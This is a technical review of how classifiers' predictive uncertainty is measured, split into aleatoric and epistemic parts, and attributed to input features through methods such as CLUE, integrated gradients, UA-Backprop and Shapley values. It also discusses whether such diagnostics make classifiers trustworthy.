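# Estimating the Sources and Strength of Uncertainty in a Classifier's Decisions, and Whether This Makes the Classifier Trustworthy

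## What makes a classifier uncertain, and how the amount is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, or classes. It takes features, such as a patient's age and test results, and outputs a probability for each class. Uncertainty quantification, a part of statistics and machine learning, tries to measure how uncertain a classifier's prediction is in a particular case. Newer work also tries to trace that uncertainty to a cause, such as a blurred patch in an image, a faulty sensor, careless labelling, or too few similar examples in the training data. Researchers hope that people who see both the amount of uncertainty and its cause can check whether a classifier's decisions are sensible and fair.

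Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, write a classifier as a function $f$ that maps a list of features $x$ to a list of class probabilities $f_c(x)$, which add up to one. Training adjusts the function's weights to fit labelled examples. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, use the example of a breast-cancer classifier whose features include medical test results and family history. An output of (0.9, 0.1) means a 90% probability of cancer and a 10% probability of no cancer, and a threshold on the first number separates high-risk from low-risk patients.

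### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some patients with cancer have the same test results and history as patients without it, so the two classes overlap. If 30 of every 100 women with a certain record have cancer, the best possible output for that record is 0.3, and collecting more records with the same columns wouldn't improve on it.

Imperfect measurement makes the overlap worse. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish the value on file, $X$, from the true value behind it, $Z$, and split the variance of the outcome $Y$ accordingly:

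$$Var(Y|x) = E[Var(Y|Z)\,|\,x] + Var(E[Y|Z]\,|\,x)$$

The first term is the average variance that would remain with a perfect instrument, and the second is the variance that the real instrument adds. Suppose that half the women with a given reading have a hormone level associated with a 10% risk of cancer, and the other half have a level associated with a 50% risk. The best output for that reading is 0.3. The variance is 0.21, of which 0.17 would remain with a perfect instrument and 0.04 comes from the real instrument's error. A relevant feature that nobody recorded is the limiting case, equivalent to a measurement so noisy that it carries no information.

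Wrong labels are trickier because they can push the output in either direction. Gruber and colleagues show that the probability of a record being labeled "cancer" equals the true probability of cancer, plus the probability of a false "cancer" label, minus the probability of a false "healthy" label. Even with unlimited data of the same quality, a classifier would learn this sum rather than the true probability. If clerks mislabel one record in ten at random, a true risk of 5% becomes an apparent risk of 14%, and the classifier seems less certain than it should. But if the true risk is 50% and four in ten cancers are mislabeled "healthy", the apparent risk is 30%, and the classifier seems too certain. Labels can also depend on who assigns them. In one study that Gruber and colleagues cite, experts from different institutes who coded the same survey answers by occupation agreed 57% of the time,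 while pairs from the same institute agreed about 71% or 84% of the time, depending on the institute.

Sparse data is another source of uncertainty. Breast cancer is more common in older patients, so a training set may hold few young ones. Many functions will fit the older patients about equally well but give different answers for the young, and there is too little data to tell which is right. A related problem is an unsuitable model, such as a straight-line formula for a risk that rises and then levels off. Gruber and colleagues reject the view that a large neural network solves this problem because it can approximate almost any function, since that view assumes that every relevant feature is recorded without error. Missing records cause similar problems when the gaps are related to the diagnosis, as they would be if the sickest patients skipped a test.

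Finally, the patients a classifier is used on may differ from those in its training data. This is called distribution shift, and it can happen when a hospital serves a different population or changes its measurement protocol. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a photographer who trains a classifier on photographs of animals from European cities and zoos, then uses it on safari. The classifier may do fairly well on elephants, which were in the zoo photographs, but it has no class for zebras.

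Researchers usually sort these origins into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. More data of the same kind would not remove it, though a more reliable clinical test might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) classifies modelling assumptions, small or unrepresentative training sets and distribution shift as epistemic sources. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the division a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

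### Entropy and its two parts

The usual measure of predictive uncertainty in classification is entropy:

$$H(x) = -\sum_c f_c(x)\,\ln f_c(x)$$

Entropy is zero when one class gets all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable. With two classes and natural logarithms, the maximum is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. An output of (0.99, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.056. Outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both have an entropy of 0.325, because entropy doesn't depend on which class is more probable. Bhatt and colleagues consider this useful when a classifier refers difficult cases to a doctor, since only the amount of uncertainty matters at that point.

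A simpler measure is one minus the probability of the predicted class. This would equal the chance of a wrong decision if the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, but they almost never are. *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025) concludes that any estimate of aleatoric uncertainty has to rest on the classifier's own distribution, which is most likely wrong. Entropy has the same limitation, because it measures how spread out the classifier's probabilities are but not whether that spread matches the real rate of error (calibration).

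Entropy on its own also can't distinguish an ambiguous patient from an unfamiliar one. For that, the standard method needs an ensemble: several models, or several random versions of one model, that each make a prediction for the same patient. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) set out the reasoning in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. Average the members' predictions and take the entropy of the average. This is the total uncertainty. Now suppose that one particular member has the right weights. Any entropy left in its prediction concerns the patient, since there is no longer any doubt about the model. The mean of the members' separate entropies is therefore the aleatoric part. Whatever remains of the total must come from not knowing which member to believe, and this is the epistemic part. With $M$ members, predictions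 $p_m$ and average prediction $\bar{p}$:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{total} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{aleatoric} + \underbrace{H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{epistemic}$$

The epistemic part estimates the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much uncertainty about the label would fall, on average, if the right weights were known. It can't be negative, because the average of several predictions is always at least as spread out as the individual predictions are on average.

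Four patients and an ensemble of two show how the arithmetic works:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.063 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

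For the first patient, the members are each fairly confident but contradict each other. For the second, both members put the odds at even. The average prediction and the total uncertainty are the same for both patients, but the first patient's uncertainty could be reduced with more training records of similar people, while the second's requires a better test. A small epistemic part can still reflect a large disagreement. In the third row, the two members' estimates of the cancer risk differ by 30 percentage points, but the epistemic part is only 0.063, about a ninth of the total.

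Depeweg and colleagues tested whether separating epistemic uncertainty from the total helps a model repeatedly choose which new data points to learn from. They used three small simulated tasks in which the models predicted numbers rather than classes. After 150 rounds, choosing points by epistemic uncertainty gave clearly better predictions than choosing by total uncertainty in two of the tasks, with test log-likelihoods (higher is better) of −1.79 against −1.92 and 1.18 against 0.57. The results were about equal in the third task because total and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together.

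### Where the ensemble members come from

The most direct way to get an ensemble is to train the same network several times. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defines a deep ensemble as a set of networks that share one architecture and one training set and differ only in their random seeds, which determine such things as the initial weights and the order of the examples. This is enough for the networks to learn quite different solutions, which tend to agree where data is plentiful and disagree where it is sparse. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard. The drawback is that five members take five times the computation and storage of one. Ensembles commonly have five members, and adding more brings diminishing returns, though the benchmark in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, uses ten.

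Monte Carlo dropout is an alternative that requires training only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's internal units at each step so that the units don't come to depend on one another too closely. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout it stays on while the same patient's record goes through the network many times. Each pass uses a different random subset of units, so it acts as a different member of an ensemble. But the subsets are closely related, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, especially for inputs far from the training data. The result also depends on the dropout rate, which the engineer has to choose.

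With either method, the epistemic part reflects only variation between members. If every member learns from the same files, and those files miss four cancers in ten, the members can agree closely on a wrong risk.

### From a prediction to its causes

A doctor can't tell from an entropy of 0.69 what to look at. To identify the relevant features, researchers have turned to feature attribution, which they developed to explain predictions. An attribution method gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output, usually by comparison with a baseline, or reference input. For example, if a classifier outputs a cancer probability of 0.3 for a reference patient and 0.8 for the patient in question, a method might credit 0.35 of the difference to lump size and 0.20 to family history, and subtract 0.05 for age. Many methods guarantee that the scores add up to the whole difference, as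 they do here.

Perez and colleagues observe that the same method works on any single number a classifier produces, so it can be applied to entropy instead of the class probability to give an uncertainty attribution. This attribution differs from the first explanation because a feature that raises the probability of cancer from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the entropy, while one that raises it from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers it. In a photograph from a cats-versus-dogs task, the regions that added to the entropy included a leash and a human hand.

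Part of the difficulty is that this answer looks reasonable. *Uncertainty in XAI* (2024), a review of explanation methods, warns against confusing plausibility with faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what drives the model. An odd-looking attribution may mean that the classifier relies on something odd, or that the attribution method has misrepresented a sensible classifier. Looking at the picture won't always show which is true.

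### Trusted and trustworthy

People may misuse a classifier they trust too much, or leave a good one unused because they trust it too little. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) treats trust as an attitude of the user and trustworthiness as a property of the model. A model is trustworthy with respect to a "contract", a specific thing people count on it to do, if it can do that thing. Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. If doctors trust a diagnostic tool because its interface looks good, their trust is unwarranted even if the tool is accurate, because they would still trust it if its accuracy dropped. To test whether trust is warranted, researchers could measure it, secretly make the model better or worse, and measure it again. Warranted trust should rise or fall with the model's quality.

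Asking users how much they trust a system is a poor test of the system, because users may misperceive how trustworthy it is (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026). Many experiments instead count how often people follow the model's advice, ideally separating the cases where the advice was right from those where it was wrong.

Jacovi and colleagues also explain how an uncertainty estimate could make a model more trustworthy without making it more accurate. If a classifier is right only half the time, but its errors follow a pattern and an explanation reveals that pattern, users can rely on it in the cases where it tends to be right and disregard it elsewhere. On this account, trusting a model's correctness means being confident that one can tell its correct decisions from its mistakes, and a good uncertainty estimate provides that confidence.

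### The case for showing people the uncertainty

Bhatt and colleagues make the broadest argument that uncertainty estimates help the people around a model, for three reasons. The first is fairness. If the training data includes few young patients, the classifier may make more errors on them, and the scarcity should cause high epistemic uncertainty. Developers could run the classifier on a validation set that matches the hospital's real patients, see which groups have high epistemic uncertainty, and collect more data on them.

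Estimating uncertainty can also improve decisions. If missing a cancer is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the classifier should flag anyone whose risk exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%, and a bare "no cancer" doesn't show whether a patient is near that threshold. The hospital can also have the classifier pass a case to a doctor whenever its estimated chance of error exceeds 5%. This works only if the estimate is accurate, since an underconfident classifier would send the doctor cases unnecessarily and an overconfident one would fail to pass on cases it is likely to get wrong.

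Bhatt and colleagues say the aim should be appropriate trust, which may well mean less trust. They want people to be able to tell when the model is dependable and when it isn't.

The argument is plausible, but it comes from a literature review, and Bhatt and colleagues say it holds only if the estimates are well calibrated and well communicated. They also acknowledge that little was known about how decision-makers use aleatoric as opposed to epistemic uncertainty. The fairness argument has a weakness too. Bhatt and colleagues cite an algorithm that used medical spending as a stand-in for illness and badly underestimated illness among Black patients. A model can predict spending with great confidence, and measuring its entropy would not reveal that spending was the wrong thing to predict.

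In *Toward a taxonomy of trust for probabilistic machine learning*, Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2023) generalise this worry by identifying four places where trust in an analysis can break down: the choice of data, the translation of the problem into mathematics, the algorithm and the code. An uncertainty estimate depends on all four, so faults in any of them affect it. One member of the team helped build a forecast of the 2020 US presidential election for *The Economist*. Some of its assumptions about how the states' results move together were flawed, and the forecasters noticed some of the errors only after publication, when certain uncertainty ranges looked implausible.

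Such diagnostics therefore let people check a classifier's decisions only if three conditions hold. First, the estimated amount of uncertainty has to be right, so that the classifier is more likely to be wrong about patients with high scores. Second, the named source has to be right. If the diagnostic attributes the uncertainty to a blood test, a cleaner result from that test should reduce it. Third, people who see the amount and the source have to judge the classifier's decisions better than people who don't, whether they are judging one patient's diagnosis or the treatment of a whole group. The third condition could fail even if the first two hold, because doctors might misread the numbers or have no time to look at them.

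## Attributing uncertainty with gradients, paths and counterfactual inputs

One family of uncertainty attribution methods changes the features in a patient's record and measures how the entropy of the classifier's prediction changes. Getting started is easy with a neural network, because the software used to train it can also compute the slope of the entropy with respect to any feature.

### Sensitivity analysis

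Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, computed this slope separately for the epistemic and the aleatoric part. If $U$ is either part, the sensitivity to feature $i$ is the average size of the slope over $N$ test inputs:

$$I_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial U(x_n)}{\partial x_{n,i}}\right|$$

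Their models predicted numbers rather than classes, so $U$ was a standard deviation, but the same calculation works for entropy. They ran each test input through the network 40,000 times, using 200 random draws of the weights and, for each, 200 random draws of an extra input representing unrecorded factors. Variation between weight draws gave the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and variation within each weight draw gave the aleatoric part.

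They first tried the method on artificial data from the formula $y = 7\sin(x_1) + 3|\cos(x_2/2)|\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise. The first feature sets the shape of the curve, and examples become scarce as it grows. The second sets the amount of noise. The analysis correctly linked epistemic uncertainty to the first feature and aleatoric uncertainty to the second.

In a real dataset about ship engines, two features, the temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor, had the same value in every record. They barely affected the model's predictions but had high epistemic sensitivity, because they never varied in its training data. This sensitivity is a good reason to monitor the air temperature, but it can't explain why the model is less certain about one engine record than another, since the temperature is the same in both.

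The slope tells us what a small change would do from here, not how much of the existing uncertainty a feature accounts for. With two classes and a predicted cancer probability $p$, the slope of the entropy is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i} = \ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}$$

At $p = 0.5$ the logarithm is zero, so every feature has a sensitivity of zero for the patient whose entropy is highest. The slopes also come in different units, such as entropy per year of age and entropy per millimetre of lump, and they don't add up to any total. Another drawback, which Depeweg and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method considers each feature in isolation.

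Images are harder to handle. In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) took a handwritten digit with high entropy and changed all its pixel values slightly in the direction that reduced the entropy fastest. The entropy fell, but the new image was the old digit covered in faint noise, some of it in places that are black in every training image. The classifier had become confident about an image that no one would write, and the image didn't show why the classifier had been uncertain about the original digit.

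### CLUE

Antorán and colleagues therefore restrict the search to realistic inputs. Their method, CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations), looks for a counterfactual input, a slightly changed version of the original that the classifier would classify with confidence. It uses a generative model, a program that has learned to produce new examples resembling its training data.

The generative model in CLUE is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. One, the encoder, compresses an input into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and the other, the decoder, turns a code back into an input. For the handwritten digits, the encoder reduces 784 pixels to 20 numbers. The decoder has learned from real digits, so small changes to a code tend to produce another plausible digit rather than noise.

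The search starts from the code of the original input $x_0$. In each round, CLUE decodes the current code $z$ into an input $\mu(z)$, runs the classifier on it, and adjusts the code to reduce

$$L(z) = H(\mu(z)) + \lambda\,\lVert \mu(z) - x_0\rVert_1$$

The first term is the classifier's uncertainty about the decoded input. The second is the sum of the absolute changes to all features, which encourages solutions that leave most features unchanged, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search runs for at most 35 rounds.

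CLUE then compares the result with the original. In tabular data, it highlights every change to a categorical feature and any numerical feature that has moved by at least 15 percentile points. In an image, it squares the difference at each pixel and keeps the sign, which makes small differences less visible. A positive score means that adding ink there would make the classifier more certain. CLUE can therefore highlight something missing, such as a stroke the writer left out.

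CLUE may give more than one answer for the same input. In COMPAS, a dataset on whether US defendants reoffended, the classifier was uncertain about a woman over 45 with a felony charge and one prior conviction. Antorán and colleagues ran CLUE several times from slightly different starting codes. In one run, changing the charge to a misdemeanour and removing the prior conviction made the classifier confident. In another, the classifier became confident when the defendant was changed to a man aged 25 to 45 with the same charge and conviction. A further run changed the woman's age and race but didn't reduce the uncertainty enough to pass the threshold for a confident decision.

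The uncertainty could be attributed either to her criminal record or to her age and sex, since both counterfactuals are valid. Antorán and colleagues regard this variety as useful because a single counterfactual may miss important features, but someone who sees only one could easily mistake it for the whole explanation. Each successful run shows that the classifier is more confident about the changed input, which anyone can verify by running the classifier on that input. It doesn't show how much of the original entropy each changed feature accounted for, or anything about cause and effect in the world.

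A more serious problem is that the explanation may describe the autoencoder instead of the classifier. If the latent code is too short, the autoencoder can't reproduce unusual details. It may turn an oddly written 7 into a tidy one, which lowers the entropy before the search begins. CLUE will then highlight whatever the autoencoder smoothed away, whether or not that detail made the classifier uncertain. Antorán and colleagues observed this with small autoencoders. Larger ones preserved more of the original uncertainty and led to smaller changes, and the classifier was just as certain about the final inputs. Training a good autoencoder takes plenty of data, though the data can be unlabeled. Patients from a small group are a particular concern, because an autoencoder that has seen few of them may well reconstruct them as more typical patients.

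*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) deliberately builds its uncertainty estimate from the errors made in reconstructing each feature, so each feature's error is its contribution to the estimate. This avoids the mismatch between the estimate and the explanation, but the estimate then measures how badly a record is reconstructed rather than how spread out the classifier's probabilities are.

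Even with a good autoencoder, the search can get stuck. *LeapFactual* (2025), a paper on counterfactual images, notes that such searches need a differentiable objective and that the gradients can vanish during backpropagation through the classifier or the generative model. The latent codes also mix features that matter for the class with features that don't, so it is hard to change one without changing the other.

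### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients is a feature attribution method that divides up a total, which neither slopes nor counterfactual differences do. It moves from a baseline $x^0$ to the actual input $x$ in small steps. At each step it multiplies the slope for every feature by the amount that the feature has just changed, then adds up the results feature by feature. Perez and colleagues apply it to entropy:

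$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial H\big(x^0+\alpha(x-x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. At every step, the features' contributions add up to the change in entropy, so over the whole path they add up to $H(x) - H(x^0)$, a property called completeness.

Suppose a baseline patient has a 1% risk of cancer and therefore an entropy of 0.056. Another patient has a larger lump and a family history of cancer. In a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up evidence on the log-odds scale, the lump might contribute 3.4 and the family history 1.2. Together they raise the risk to 50% and the entropy to 0.693. Integrated gradients attributes 0.471 of the 0.637 increase in entropy to the lump and 0.166 to the family history. Sensitivity analysis would assign zero to both features.

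The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline patient had a risk of 30%, the baseline entropy would be 0.611. The attributions for the second patient would then add up to only 0.082, leaving most of her uncertainty unexplained. They would still be complete in the technical sense, because completeness only requires them to add up to the difference in entropy between the two patients.

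For images, the baseline is usually all black or all white. The formula multiplies each slope by $x_i - x_i^0$, so with a black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of zero. This is a problem if, for example, a white 4 on a black background has a nearly closed top and could be a 9. The gap at the top makes the digit ambiguous, but its pixels are black, so they can't receive any of the uncertainty. With a white baseline they could, but the white strokes would get zero.

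Some researchers average the results from a black and a white baseline. That deals with the zeros, but the path still includes faded images unlike anything in the training data, and Perez and colleagues blame these for much of the noise in the attributions. The patient example has the same flaw, since its path includes people with half a family history. A blank image also belongs to no class, so there is no reason to expect a classifier to be confident about it. If the classifier isn't confident, the attributions won't add up to the full entropy.

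### A path that starts from a confident input

Perez and colleagues combine a counterfactual input with integration along a path. Like CLUE, their method needs a classifier with gradients and a variational autoencoder. It builds the path in four steps:

1. Search the latent codes for an input that is close to the original and that the classifier assigns almost entirely to the class it already predicts. This is the baseline.
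2. Search again without requiring confidence, to find the code that best reconstructs the original.
3. Draw a straight line between the two codes and decode the points along it. In pixel space this is a curve, along which a clean digit gradually turns into the ambiguous one.
4. Add a straight line in pixel space from the reconstruction to the original, to make up for the decoder's errors.

The first search solves

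$$z^0 = \arg\min_z\left[d(\psi(z),x)+\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j^2\right]\quad\text{such that}\quad f_{\hat c}(\psi(z))\approx 1$$

where $\psi$ is the decoder, $d$ is a measure of distance, $m$ is the length of the code and $\hat c$ is the predicted class. The squared term discourages extreme codes, which may decode into unrealistic images.

Writing $\delta(\alpha)$ for the input at point $\alpha$ on the path, the attribution to pixel $i$ is

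$$attr_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial H(\delta(\alpha))}{\partial \delta_i(\alpha)}\,\frac{d\delta_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The first factor is the pixel's effect on the entropy at that point, and the second is how fast the pixel is changing. If a pixel doesn't affect the classifier's output, the first factor is zero, so the pixel gets no attribution even if the decoder changes it. CLUE can still attribute uncertainty to such a pixel, because its attribution is the change itself.

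The contributions again add up to $H(x) - H(x^0)$, but now $H(x^0)$ is close to zero, so they account for nearly all of $H(x)$. The unexplained part is $H(x^0)$ itself, which depends on where the first search stopped. If it stopped at an input with probabilities of (0.99, 0.01), $H(x^0)$ would be 0.056, about 8% of a total of 0.693. Approximating the integral with a limited number of steps (50 for small greyscale images and 25 for larger colour ones) adds a little more error.

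With an ensemble, the same procedure can attribute the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and subtracting this attribution from that of the total gives the attribution of the epistemic part. Because the total is close to zero at the baseline and neither part can be negative, both parts are also close to zero there, so both attributions are nearly complete.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Suppose a classifier is uncertain only about patients who have both an irregular lump and a borderline blood test. A path that changes the lump first and the blood test second attributes all the entropy to the blood test, because the entropy doesn't change until the test does. The reverse order attributes it all to the lump. If the two features play symmetrical roles, a straight path attributes half to each. All three attributions are complete,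 so completeness cannot be used to choose between them. The argument for the autoencoder's path is that it stays among realistic inputs, where the classifier's behaviour is more meaningful. In the tests by Perez and colleagues, this mattered more for photographs of faces than for small greyscale images.

The explanation also depends on the baseline's class. The baseline is a confident example of the class that the classifier already favours, even if that class is wrong. If a patient has cancer but the classifier puts her risk at 45%, the method would explain what stops her from looking clearly healthy. A doctor might prefer to know what stops her from looking clearly ill, which could involve different features.

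Perez and colleagues tested how much the autoencoder matters by varying the length of its latent code. Performance levelled off at about 32 numbers and stayed steady well beyond 200. This is reassuring about the autoencoder's size but less so about its training data, because all the versions learned from the same images and could share the same blind spots. The method also works only on data for which a generative model can produce realistic examples, such as faces, handwriting or clothes.

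Each explanation takes two searches and dozens of gradient calculations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its features, describes path integration with many steps as requiring too much computation to be practical for a model with a trillion parameters.

### UA-Backprop

*Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) presents UA-Backprop, a method that passes the uncertainty backwards through the network to the pixels in three stages. It uses neither the generative model nor the search.

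Entropy is a sum with one term per class, so the first stage, splitting it by class, is simple. An output of (0.9, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.325, of which 0.095 comes from the probable class and 0.230 from the improbable one. The same split works for an ensemble's total uncertainty and for both of its parts.

The second stage moves these amounts to the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. Each class's amount goes mostly to its own logit, with the rest shared among the others. In the third stage, an existing gradient method produces a map of the pixels that influence each logit. UA-Backprop rescales each map so that its scores add up to one. With $S$ ensemble members, the final attribution is

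$$M(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_i U_{z_i^s}\,M_i^s(x)$$

where $U_{z_i^s}$ is the uncertainty that has reached logit $i$ of member $s$ and $M_i^s(x)$ is that logit's map.

The scores add up to the entire uncertainty without a baseline, but only because of the rescaling. The weights at each stage add up to one, so replacing the maps with random ones would give the same total. Completeness is more informative in the path method, where the total comes from tracking how entropy changes between two inputs. For the rescaled scores, only tests can show whether the right pixels have high scores.

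Wang and colleagues also require every score to be positive, reasoning that features are always imperfect and so can only add to the uncertainty. This makes the maps easier to read, but UA-Backprop therefore cannot show when a feature reduces uncertainty, which is common. For example, if a clear scan settles most of the doubt left by a blood test, integrated gradients would give the scan a negative score, but UA-Backprop cannot.

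The rescaling depends on two settings, called temperatures, which control how sharply the scores concentrate on a few pixels. Wang and colleagues used one pair of values for greyscale digits and another for colour images. Moderate changes made little difference to their test scores, but a very low temperature would concentrate the uncertainty on a handful of pixels and a very high one would spread it almost evenly. A map may therefore look sharply focused partly because of the settings.

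UA-Backprop's main advantage is speed. It took 0.46 seconds to explain a small colour photograph, compared with 18.43 seconds for CLUE. But it needs an ensemble or some other way to sample the weights, and it performed worse with a single network, whose entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty.

### Adding a variance output

All the methods so far explain a quantity computed from the model's predictions. In *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025) instead train the model to output its uncertainty directly. They designed the method for regression, where a model predicts a number, such as how many days a patient will spend in hospital.

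They take an existing network and add a second output for the variance, which requires only one more column of weights in the last layer. Then they train the network further on a loss that, for each example, is proportional to

$$\ln \hat\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\hat\mu)^2}{\hat\sigma^2}$$

where $y$ is the true value, $\hat\mu$ is the prediction and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the predicted variance. A larger variance shrinks the second term but increases the first. If the squared error for a certain kind of patient averages 9, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance is also 9. The network can therefore learn where its errors tend to be large without anyone labelling the noisy cases.

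Once the variance is an ordinary output, any standard explanation tool can attribute it to the features. Iversen and colleagues use integrated gradients, among other tools. For a two-class classifier, they suggest explaining the entropy instead, or working with the logits.

The method needs no generative model or ensemble, but it needs extra training, which can be unstable. Iversen and colleagues reduce this risk by training the network to predict the value first and introducing the variance only afterwards. The method also covers only aleatoric uncertainty. The variance is a prediction learned from the training data, so it may be far too low for a patient unlike anyone in that data. The explanation also has the weaknesses of whichever tool produces it. With integrated gradients, for example, the attributions explain only the difference between the predicted variance for the input and that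 for the baseline.

*Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) applies a similar idea to a network that takes data from gyroscopes and star trackers and outputs a variance and a correction to the gyroscope readings. Integrated gradients attributed both outputs mainly to the gyroscopes, especially the one for the y-axis, and hardly at all to the star trackers. This attribution is equally consistent with a noisy y-axis gyroscope and with a sound one that the network relies on more than its other inputs.

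## Dividing uncertainty among inputs with Shapley values and covariances

If an irregular lump and a borderline blood test make a classifier uncertain only in combination, the share of the uncertainty assigned to each depends on which changes first. The Shapley value averages each input's share over every possible order. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among players. It doesn't need gradients, so it works for decision trees as well as neural networks. Another approach, for ensembles, explains each member's prediction separately and measures how much the explanations differ.

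### Averaging over every order

Imagine uncovering a patient's record one feature at a time. Some number $v$, such as the average prediction for patients who match what is visible so far, changes at each step, and the feature just uncovered gets credit for the change. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. With $d$ features,

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

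The sum is over all sets $S$ of features other than $j$. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $j$.

Shapley proved that only this formula has all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the difference between $v$ with everything known and $v$ with nothing known, which is completeness again. Two features that always make the same difference get the same share, and a feature that never makes a difference gets zero. If $v$ is the sum of two quantities, a feature's share of $v$ is the sum of its shares of the two, so its shares of aleatoric and epistemic entropy add up to its share of total entropy.

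### Entropy in place of the prediction

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what ordinary attribution misses. An outcome $Y$ follows a normal distribution with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$, where $X$ and $Z$ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best prediction of $Y$ is $X$, so ordinary attribution gives $X$ all the credit for the prediction and $Z$ none. Yet $Z$ alone determines how far $Y$ is likely to fall from the prediction.

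Watson and colleagues therefore replace the prediction with conditional entropy, the entropy of the outcome once certain features are known. In the version they use for their experiments, $v$ is the average entropy among cases that match on the known features:

$$v_{H^*}(S) = E\big[H(Y|X)\,\big|\,X_S = x_S\big]$$

The entropy of $Y$ in the example is $\ln Z + 1.419$, and the average of $\ln Z$ is −1. The share of $Z$ is therefore $\ln Z + 1$, which is 0.89 when $Z$ is 0.9 and −1.30 when $Z$ is 0.1. The share of $X$ is always zero.

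The same calculation works for a classifier. Suppose the average entropy over all patients is 0.5, and one patient has a borderline blood test and a small lump. The average entropy is 0.6 among patients with the same blood test result as hers and 0.3 among patients with the same small lump. Her own entropy, with both features known, is 0.65.

| Order | Blood test | Lump |
|---|---|---|
| Blood test first | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.65 − 0.6 = 0.05 |
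| Lump first | 0.65 − 0.3 = 0.35 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
| Shapley value | 0.225 | −0.075 |

The shares add up to 0.15, the amount by which her entropy exceeds the population average. They don't explain the average itself, which is 0.5. If a classifier were equally unsure about every patient, each patient's shares would add up to zero, however high the entropy was.

The lump's negative share can also mislead. It is negative because small lumps usually go with confident predictions, but if a doctor already has the blood result, the lump raises the entropy slightly, from 0.6 to 0.65. A share of zero can be just as misleading. A feature that adds 0.1 when it comes first and subtracts 0.1 when it comes second has a Shapley value of zero, although it matters in both orders. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that each step is easy to interpret on its own, but that averaging the steps blurs their meaning.

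The Shapley value's division is partly a convention. On their own, the blood test adds 0.1 and the lump subtracts 0.2, which would put the woman 0.1 below average. She is 0.15 above it, so the combination of the two features adds 0.25. The Shapley value splits that 0.25 equally. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a proportional rule, which splits it according to the size of each feature's separate effect. The blood test would then get a third and the lump two-thirds, making their final shares 0.183 and −0.033. These also add up to 0.15, but under this rule a feature's shares of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty need not add up to its share of the total. The paper suggests computing both versions and treating disagreement between their rankings as a warning that the case is complicated.

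### Two entropy games

Game theorists call a choice of $v$ a game. Watson and colleagues also define a second entropy game, in which $v$ is the uncertainty of someone who knows only the features in $S$:

$$v_H(S) = H(Y|x_S)$$

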